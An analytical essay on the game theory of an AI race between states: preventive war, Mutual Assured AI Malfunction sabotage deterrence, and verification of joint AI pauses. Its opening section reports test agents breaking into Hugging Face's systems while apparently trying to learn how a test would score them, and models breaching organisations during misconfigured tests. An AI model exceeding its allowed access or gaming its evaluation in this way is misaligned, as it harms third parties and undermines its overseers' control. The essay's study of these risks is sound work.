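In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

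These cases are evidence that barriers can fail even when specialists build them, and that the people responsible may be slow to notice. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after it discovered the attack, so they had not permanently escaped its control. But for about a week after the attack began, nobody at the company knew about it. A week is a long time in a military crisis, and the other side would be deciding how to respond without knowing whether the attack was deliberate.

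The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. They broke into a real company in pursuit of this narrow goal, which fits the claim that access and resources are useful for many purposes. The break-in doesn't show that they would have kept going once they had reached it.

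The incidents also do not show that a military system would behave in the same way. The OpenAI agents were being tested on their hacking ability, which made a break-in more likely, and they controlled no weapons. Armed forces can isolate their networks more strictly and give a system fewer powers. But the Pentagon is buying models from the same laboratories, and enemies will try to make its systems fail. A government that had set k close to zero for such agents should now raise it. It would learn more from similar accidents inside armed forces, but those are likely to be secret, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence of safety.

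## Would a state that is falling behind attack first?

A state that is losing a race can also try to stop its rival by force. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes preventive attacks, which a state makes because it expects its rival to be stronger later, from preemptive attacks, which it makes because it thinks its rival is about to strike. Preemption makes sense only if striking first gives an advantage, while prevention requires only that the rival's power is growing, so prevention is the more obvious worry in a race for superintelligence.

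### Why war is a puzzle

War harms both sides, so both should prefer a deal that gives them what they could expect from fighting, without the destruction. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states fight anyway.

Suppose Blue and Red dispute a prize worth 100. Blue has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Blue can expect 50 from fighting and Red 30, so any division that gives Blue between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. This bargaining range is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs, and it exists whatever the odds of victory. A weak state would get a smaller share but would still prefer it to war, so weakness does not explain why a state would fight.

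Fearon argued that rational states fail to find such a deal for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

Being first to superintelligence looks like a prize that two states cannot divide. Powell (2006) treats indivisible prizes as a form of the commitment problem rather than a separate reason to fight. The states could in principle draw lots for the prize, so the problem is whether the loser would accept the result instead of fighting.

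### Hidden strength

Suppose Red is either weak, with a 20 per cent chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 60 per cent chance. Red knows which, but Blue knows only that there is a 40 per cent chance Red is strong. Each side still loses 10 by fighting, so a weak Red will settle for 10 and a strong one for 50.

Blue can offer 50, which guarantees peace and leaves it with 50, or it can offer 10. A weak Red would accept 10, leaving Blue with 90, and a strong Red would fight, leaving Blue with 30 on average. The low offer is worth 66 to Blue on average, so Blue makes it despite the 40 per cent chance of war.

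A strong Red can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak Red would say the same thing to get 50 instead of 10. A mediator can't solve it either, because Blue could expect 54 from going to war and would reject a plan that gave Red 50 in every case. Baliga and Sjöström show that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when states have private information about the balance of power. But if states are hiding only how much a war would hurt them, they would all accept a division in proportion to their strength.

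AI makes strength easy to hide, since satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what algorithms it runs. Demonstrating a new cyber weapon can also make it useless, because the rival learns which vulnerability to fix. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. If each put its chances at 70 per cent in the example above, each would demand at least 60 out of 100, and no deal could satisfy both.

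### A rival that will soon be too strong to resist

The commitment problem can cause a war even if both states know everything about each other. Suppose Blue is the frontrunner and Red is the laggard. The prize now yields 1 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, Red values next period's 1 at 0.9 today and the one after that at 0.81, so the whole prize is worth 10.

If Red attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the prize permanently, but it loses a share c of the prize in every period because of the war. Fighting is therefore worth 10 × (0.5 − c). If Red stays at peace, Blue has superintelligence by the next period, and Red expects nothing from then on. Blue can give Red at most all of this period's prize before that happens, so peace is worth at most 1. Red attacks if 10 × (0.5 − c) is greater than 1, that is, if c is below 0.4.

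Suppose c is 0.1 for both states. War is then worth 4 to each and wastes 2. Both would do better if Blue gave Red 5 of the 10 and they kept the peace. But Blue can hand over only 1 before it becomes dominant, and after that it would have no reason to hand over the other 4. Red knows this, so it attacks, because it expects 4 from war and only 1 from peace.

Treaties often hold because other states can punish whoever breaks them. No one could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so superintelligence makes the commitment problem severe. Red might gladly share in the wealth from Blue's superintelligence if it could be sure that Blue would share it.

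Patience doesn't help prevent an attack, because the more the two states care about the future, the less Blue's concessions today can compensate Red for falling behind. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prize is worth 100, and Red attacks if c is below 0.49.

### What would make the laggard wait?

If a sudden shift is still far off, Red has no reason to attack immediately. Red can take its present share and attack later, as long as it still has an even chance of winning. The danger of an attack is greatest in the last period before the shift, if Red can tell when that is.

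Suppose Red's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero in five equal steps instead of one, with c still at 0.1 for both states. Blue, the state that is pulling ahead, can now keep the peace, but only by letting Red have the whole prize for five periods. That is worth 4.1 to Red, slightly more than the 4 it could expect from war. Four periods would be worth only 3.4, so Red would still prefer to fight.

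Red may also expect to catch up again. If it would get nothing for three periods and then recover its half of the prize, peace is worth up to 4.3 and it should wait. If it would get nothing for four periods, peace is worth just under 4 and it should attack.

**Nuclear retaliation.** Suppose c is 0.1 and a nuclear war would add 50 to Red's losses, five times everything at stake. Red should then attack only if the chance of the war turning nuclear is below 6 per cent. That limit rises to 22 per cent if Red fears defeat so much that it counts life under an all-powerful rival as a loss of 20, which it would also suffer if it lost the war.

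**Doubt.** Red may not be sure that the shift is coming. Suppose it would keep half the prize if Blue never became dominant. The table shows how likely the shift must be before Red should attack:

| Cost of war to Red (c) | If Blue gives Red this period's whole prize | If they go on sharing equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 67% |
| 0.4 | No level is enough | 89% |

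In these examples, an attack is a war for the whole prize. A covert strike on a data centre might bring the attacker much smaller losses, which is one reason some analysts propose organised threats of sabotage as a deterrent.

### Fearon's doubts about AI

Fearon does not think AI will create the kind of power shift his theory describes. He explains why in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. His objections to a disarming strike, discussed earlier, also have implications for a state that has fallen behind.

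Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could overpower the weaker one, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

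Red would therefore still have bargaining power after Blue built superintelligence. A general formula in Baliga and Sjöström's survey shows how much this matters. War is unavoidable if

(δp′ − p)/(1 − δ) > φ_A + δφ_B,

where δ is the discount factor, p and p′ are the rising state's chances of winning now and in the next period, and φ_A and φ_B are what war costs the declining state and the rising state. When p is 0.5, p′ is 1 and δ is 0.9, the left side equals 4. If war would cost Blue nothing after the shift, φ_B is zero, and Red attacks if its own cost is below 4, as in the original example. But if a war would still cost Blue 4.5, less than half the value of the prize, there is a deal that Red would prefer to attacking, even if attacking cost it nothing. The loss of a few cities would surely cost Blue more than that.

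Fearon expects a threatened state to protect its deterrent instead of going to war. Russia's fears about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences can't stop. Countries worried that AI could find their submarines in the ocean might even put them in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China.

He also objects to analysts who credit AI with any power that the laws of physics allow. If a superintelligence might brainwash a country's leaders, no defence would be enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy superintelligence research everywhere, by force if necessary. He doesn't think policy can usefully start from such assumptions. That is a sensible rule for planning, but the assumptions could still be true, and a frightened government might reason the way he describes.

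States without nuclear weapons can take little reassurance from Fearon's argument, and he accepts that early users of advanced AI might seize their territory. He thinks a planned attack on a nuclear state would be improbable even if AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A sudden advance in AI might also leave too little time to build the countermeasures he describes.

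### Would a clearer view of the rival help?

Sarah Kreps cites the early Cold War to support her case for a faster, more open race. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. To reduce such uncertainty about AI, governments could follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power in use and data centres' energy use.

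Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstandings. It could predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if several governments used similar models, their forecasts might converge. She acknowledges that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage.

Her proposal addresses private information much better than it addresses the commitment problem. If Red is certain that Blue will soon be dominant, it has a stronger reason to attack than if it only suspects this.

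Openness makes war less likely if Red is already suspicious enough to attack, and more likely if it isn't. In the first row of the table, with equal sharing, Red attacks if it thinks the shift is more than 22 per cent likely. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent and learns nothing more, it never attacks. If it could see whether the shift was real, it would attack in the 20 per cent of cases where it was. But if Red starts at 40 per cent, it always attacks when it learns nothing more, and seeing the truth cuts the chance of war to 40 per cent.

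Kreps could reply that AGI, as she describes it, is a tool for prediction and planning that would not give its owner a decisive advantage. If so, seeing it clearly would reassure Red in every case. Her argument for openness is strongest if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

### Can the leader show that it would not abuse its lead?

A frontrunner could try to avoid a preventive attack by convincing its rival that the rival has nothing to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. It adapts a 1997 model by Fearon, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight, so that the state instead tries to show that it would hold back.

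In the game, Blue is either restrained or aggressive, and only Blue knows which. Blue sends a costly signal, and Red then decides whether to attack. If Red doesn't attack, Blue acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it to destroy Red's independence. Only an aggressive Blue gains from doing so.

One kind of signal is a sunk cost, which Blue pays now whatever it does later. This can work when a state wants to look tough, since mobilising an army is expensive and a state that doesn't care about a dispute may not bother. It doesn't work as a sign of restraint, because an aggressive Blue will copy any such signal that a restrained Blue is willing to send. Suppose war would cost each side 30 and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive Blue. A restrained Blue would pay up to 30 to avoid war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 130, because peace also gives it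 the chance to dominate.

Blue can also limit its own options by making a promise that carries a penalty if broken. An aggressive Blue keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least 100, as much as domination is worth. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to Blue's reputation would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a country that powerful.

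One idea is therefore to give Blue something concrete to lose. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. However, the chips would have to be worth as much to Blue as domination, and a dominant Blue might be able to take them back by force. Another idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help destroy another state's independence. Engineers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and Red would also need to know that Blue had no secret system that would help.

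Even a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once it holds so much power. In the model, Red stays at peace only if the chance of such a change is no higher than Red's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If Red would lose 30 from war and 300 from domination, the chance can be at most 10 per cent, which few governments could promise about their successors.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which Red has other doubts. Red might question whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it to destroy other states' independence. If Red thinks each of these is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 51 per cent. Red would then attack in the first row of the table, with equal sharing. But Blue could prevent this by lowering Red's estimate of the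 third probability to below about 35 per cent, without having to convince Red completely.

Some of the measures could backfire. For example, Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could give Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons programmes, but they warn that a rival might also learn from this that such weapons were being developed.

### What states have done so far

No nuclear power has yet launched a preventive war against another. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, even though it was the only country that had one for four years. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which might have cancelled the Soviet deterrent if it had worked.

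The targets of preventive attacks have been weaker states. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. According to Fearon's later paper *Fighting rather than bargaining*, the belief that no deal with Saddam Hussein over nuclear weapons could be enforced made a negotiated solution less likely before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which fits the model, in which an attack is less likely when war would be more destructive.

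The record is reassuring but short, and no nuclear power has been confident that a rival was about to become invulnerable. The Soviet Union, for example, had good reason to doubt that Reagan's missile shield would work. The model also fails to explain some wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the standard theory predicts that rising states will keep the peace while they grow stronger, yet Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they fought in the Second World War. Karl Mueller notes in the Kreps collection that the frontrunner in an AI race might attack too, using force to protect its lead if it already had AGI.

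Mueller also writes that China might not attack even if it expected to lose the race, because it could let the United States build AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that an American company had built. Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues among those who think it least likely.

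Finally, a laggard has to believe in the danger while it can still act. President Trump now talks about superintelligence in speeches, but a leader can use the word without expecting the technology to decide who rules the world. Mueller thinks outsiders will find it hard to judge how close a rival is to AGI. If Red became convinced only after Blue had a working system, an attack might come too late to succeed. But governments can also be convinced too early, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

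## Can the threat of sabotage keep superintelligence from being built?

A state that fears a rival's AI project could stop it without going to war, by corrupting its software or cutting its power supply, and a rival that expects this might never start. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy on this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

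They see MAIM partly as a description of the current situation. Red has a reason to stop Blue from building a superintelligence whether or not Blue could control it, and probably has the means. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and notes that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology.

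Red would start with espionage and covert interference, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney adds hiring criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above a country to destroy its electronics. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

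To make this standoff safer, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to verify what the other is doing, and build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation.

### The threat as a game

Suppose Blue is ahead of Red and must decide whether to race for superintelligence. If Blue holds back, each state gets a payoff of 50. If it races and succeeds, it gets 100 and Red gets 0. If Red sees the project in time, it can sabotage it. Sabotage starts a war with probability r, and war leaves each state with −100. If there is no war, sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and returns both states to 50. If it fails, Blue wins the race. All these numbers are illustrative.

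If Red sees the project, it gets 0 by doing nothing and 40 − 140r on average by sabotaging it, so it sabotages the project if r is below about 29 per cent. Blue's expected payoff from racing is 60 − 160r if Red sees the project and tries to stop it, and 100 if Red misses it.

| Risk that sabotage starts a war (r) | Does Red act? | How often Red must see the project in time for Blue to hold back |
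|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | No level is enough |
| 10% | Yes | 89% |
| 20% | Yes | 69% |
| 30% | No | The threat is empty |

Sabotage that carries little risk of war doesn't deter Blue, because if Red stops the race, Blue ends up about where it would have been without racing. If the risk is too high, Red won't dare to act. Even if Red sees everything, the threat works only when the risk of war is between 6 and 29 per cent, so using it as a safety measure means accepting a lot of danger.

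For MAIM to work, five things have to be true:

- Red sees the project in time.
- Sabotage stops it.
- Blue believes that Red will act.
- Blue is better off holding back than racing and risking sabotage.
- Retaliation stays limited.

Delaney divides the argument differently, into three steps. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless at about 70 per cent. If it did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they suggest that "assured" overstates how likely this kind of malfunction is.

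### Could Red see the project in time?

The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test when weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* casts doubt on whether the first superintelligence will leave comparable evidence.

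Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, explains why AI is hard to monitor. Spies who count chips can miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's January 2025 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals, surprised American officials. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. Each state also has reason to understate its progress. Spying to check on a rival looks much the same as spying to steal its secrets, so monitoring could itself raise tensions.

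Red can therefore miss a real attempt to build superintelligence or mistake a harmless project for one. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for such an attempt.

Suppose Red thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Blue is secretly racing. Red's spies raise the alarm in 80 per cent of real cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so only 31 per cent of alarms are real. Red should respond to an alarm only if the risk of war is below about 8 per cent. But because Red catches only 80 per cent of real cases, Blue holds back only if that risk is above 14 per cent. No level of risk meets both conditions, so the threat fails. If false alarms fell to 2 per cent of harmless cases, Red would accept a risk of up to 23 per cent, and the threat could work.

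This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for inspections, which they think could eventually supplement spying. They also argue that many of the dangers Arnold describes come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM still depends on how well states can observe their rivals' AI projects, since they decide whether to sabotage based on what they see.

A rival may also have little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Suppose Red needs three months on average to notice and decide to act, with the same chance of doing so each day. Red would act in time in 7 per cent of cases if recursion took a week, 28 per cent if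 it took a month and 86 per cent if it took six months. At a 20 per cent risk of war, recursion would have to last about three and a half months for Blue to hold back.

### Would sabotage work?

Red's task gets harder if Blue protects its projects. With perfect surveillance but sabotage that succeeds only half the time, the risk of war has to be between 14 and 20 per cent for the threat to work. If sabotage succeeds less than 40 per cent of the time, no level of risk makes the threat work.

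Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which RAND published in the same month that MAIM appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney lists the counterargument that computing power is still concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to damage. China might not even need to damage it, because the Pentagon might stop trusting American models with military work if China claimed to have hidden malicious code in them.

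Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, but they worry that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. In the game, such resistance removes the options with a low r.

MAIM therefore works better if laboratories stay vulnerable. Delaney says that its supporters might want data centres to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak defences also make models easier to steal, which conflicts with the goal in *Superintelligence Strategy* of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. It is hard to see how a laboratory could stay vulnerable to Chinese military hackers while keeping everyone else out.

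Sabotage could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The Modern War Institute essay warns that corrupted data might damage the safeguards that keep an advanced AI's goals aligned with its owner's. Its example is wartime deception, but a saboteur who poisons a training run could do similar harm. A clumsy attack might leave Blue with a working system that is harder to control.

Sabotage also has to keep working. If Red stops nine attempts in ten, Blue still has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

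### Would Blue believe the threat?

Critics complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, while AI improves gradually. Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The United States might also assume China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would trigger it, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while Blue and Red could sincerely disagree about whether Blue's AI research had become fully automatic.

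If talks fail, they say, early and limited sabotage could show Blue that it had crossed a line. But they also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a training run that fails for unknown reasons may slow Blue down but doesn't tell Blue what Red objects to. Blue might blame its own engineers or a third country.

Sabotage of a civilian project would also break with current norms, at least if it involved missiles. Delaney thinks China would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin, though less so if it were already fighting the United States over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

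### Would holding back be worth it?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that Rehman and colleagues objected that a state might as well pursue its AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. This holds in the game when sabotage carries no risk of war and Blue loses nothing beyond the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't deter. Sabotage takes time to repair, and protecting a project takes money and staff that would otherwise speed it up. A rival that kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race. But a state that carries out sabotage is already attacking its rival, and MAIM's main attraction was that the threat alone might be enough.

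A harsher objection is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, because the prize could be almost unlimited while sabotage only delays a project. If the risk of war were 20 per cent and the prize were worth more than about 240 instead of 100, Blue would race even if Red could see every attempt. If the prize were literally infinite, the objection would be too strong, since it would also rule out nuclear deterrence. With a finite prize an equilibrium can exist, but it breaks down as the prize grows. Fear of losing control makes racing less attractive. If Blue saw a one-in-five chance that its superintelligence would escape, and would lose 100 if it did, a prize of 250 would be worth only 180 on average. Blue would then hold back if Red could see at least 94 per cent of its attempts.

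Blue also has to be safe from attack when it holds back. If Red often sabotaged harmless projects by mistake, holding back would do little to protect Blue. Red would have to hold back too. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but he expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also agree to slow down.

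### Would retaliation stay limited?

Mazarr's main fear is that MAIM would tie the threat of war to a condition that nobody can define. He expects each side would study the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity, and he and his RAND colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this might start a war. If Blue expects Red to attack as soon as Red thinks Blue is close to superintelligence, Blue may attack first.

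A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, which would ease some of the pressure to retaliate. But AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so a limited attack might look like the start of a larger one.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger on the race for superintelligence, which they say can itself be considered an act of war. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. If states would attack anyway, MAIM's orderly sequence of warnings and small attacks is better than a sudden large attack, but MAIM might also lead states to attack when they otherwise would not. Whether states would attack without MAIM depends largely on whether they expect a sudden shift in power.

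### What nuclear deterrence has that sabotage lacks

In nuclear deterrence, each side can let the other move first and punish an attack afterwards, because it has weapons that would survive a first strike. If nuclear retaliation would do an attacker 1,000 units of harm, even a 5 per cent chance of it cancels out a gain of 50 units. The defender doesn't have to stop the attack or predict when it will come.

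Sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes. If Red is too late, Blue may be able to prevent any punishment, so Red has reason to act early and on doubtful evidence. Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to carry out a disarming first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM differs from MAD. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of retaliation. The comparison with Iran is more accurate than the one with MAD but less comforting, because the United States and China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

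### Alternatives proposed at RAND

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The strategy also includes better intelligence about AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents. It would also keep the ability to retaliate, so that no one could expect to get away with an attack that superintelligence had made possible.

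Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, propose a similar plan, also modelled on what stabilised the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' rapidly changing AI weapons. The aim is for the country to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

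These proposals contradict MAIM on whether states should protect their AI projects. In Mazarr's strategy, fortified data centres reassure both sides because neither can gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM they alarm the rival because it can no longer stop a bid for dominance. Mazarr takes this view because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one state control over the others. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

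If Mazarr is right, states have little reason to sabotage each other, and his strategy is clearly safer. If the change takes only weeks, MAIM is probably too slow. MAIM makes most sense if the change is fast enough to give one state a decisive lead but slow enough for the other to notice, perhaps several months to a few years. In that case resilience has a serious drawback, because a state that could no longer sabotage its rival might consider war instead. Promises of restraint would help only if the rival believed that the leading state would keep them once it had a decisive advantage.

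### Have governments adopted the idea?

Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, saw no sign that either Washington or Beijing was thinking in this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as building the best model.

His impression concerns official attitudes, and secret preparations might be quite different. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands are mandated to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when much less is at stake. Either country could therefore be ready to sabotage the other's AI without having announced a red line or adopted any of the measures that are supposed to keep MAIM stable.

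## Can rivals agree to hold back, and check that the other does?

Threats of sabotage work only under narrow conditions, and a leader's promises of restraint are hard to believe. Two states might do better to agree on limits that each can check.

### What an agreement has to change

In a trust game, an agreement only has to make each state confident enough that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to change the payoffs so that each state can expect to do worse by racing in secret than by holding back.

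Inspections can help in both games. In the trust game where a state that holds back alone gives its rival a decisive strategic advantage and gets −5, the state should hold back without inspections only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will too. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering a racing rival early enough for the state to join the race and get 2 instead. Holding back while the rival races is then worth 0.6 on average, and the state needs to be only 58 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

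In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose a state gains 2 by secretly breaking the agreement but faces a penalty of 5 if its rival finds out. If d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 2 − 5d on average, which is negative when d is above 40 per cent. Inspectors can therefore miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating. But if the gain were 10, even certain detection would not deter it, unless the rival could act early enough to take the gain away.

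A breakout is a secret dash from the agreed limit to a decisive lead. A state that completes one could ignore any penalty, so detection and response together must take less time than the breakout does. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. They discover it in time with these probabilities:

| Length of breakout | If the rival responds at once | If the response takes three months |
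|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 14% |
| 12 months | 46% | 37% |
| 18 months | 60% | 54% |
| 24 months | 71% | 66% |

With a threshold of 40 per cent, these inspections deter a 12-month breakout only if the rival can respond quickly. To deter a six-month breakout when the response takes three months, inspectors would need about a 16 per cent chance of discovering it each month.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

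*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this timing condition into a model of two countries. The follower is six months behind when the leader reaches AI that can automate the programming side of AI research. If the leader stops there and the follower races on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, catching up takes (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lag, where u is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lag when u = 3.9.

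The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year, which in Gan's scenario cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length cuts it only slightly further, to 27 per cent, but a joint pause can last longer. A 24-month pause cuts the risk to 7 per cent, and a 36-month pause to 2.3 per cent. These figures hold only if the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its AI development. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

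In the game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Compared with keeping the pause, a country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

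Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing. At Gan's prices, they will pay for monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a secret project, but nothing faster. Such monitoring has a 32 per cent chance of finding the project within 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a breakout takes less than 6.89 months, monitoring good enough to deter it costs more than a country gains from pausing.

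The critical window stays the same during the pause, but breakouts get faster, because computing power keeps doubling every six months even while both countries keep their promises. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to detection needed for deterrence | What the agreement is worth, after paying for monitoring |
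|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so at some point between months 18 and 24 both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. Gan puts the date at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs a month to restart, the date is month 14.8. A fixed deadline for detecting violations would also fail, because ten months is soon enough at the beginning, but a breakout that starts a year later takes only 8.6 months.

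Even when monitoring deters cheating, it provides little protection against a government that cheats anyway. At the 32 per cent threshold, 68 per cent of breakouts would succeed. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, but the countries would pay for less than twice as much. Racing also remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better to cheat as well. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which each country must still trust the other enough to hold back.

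### How far to trust the date

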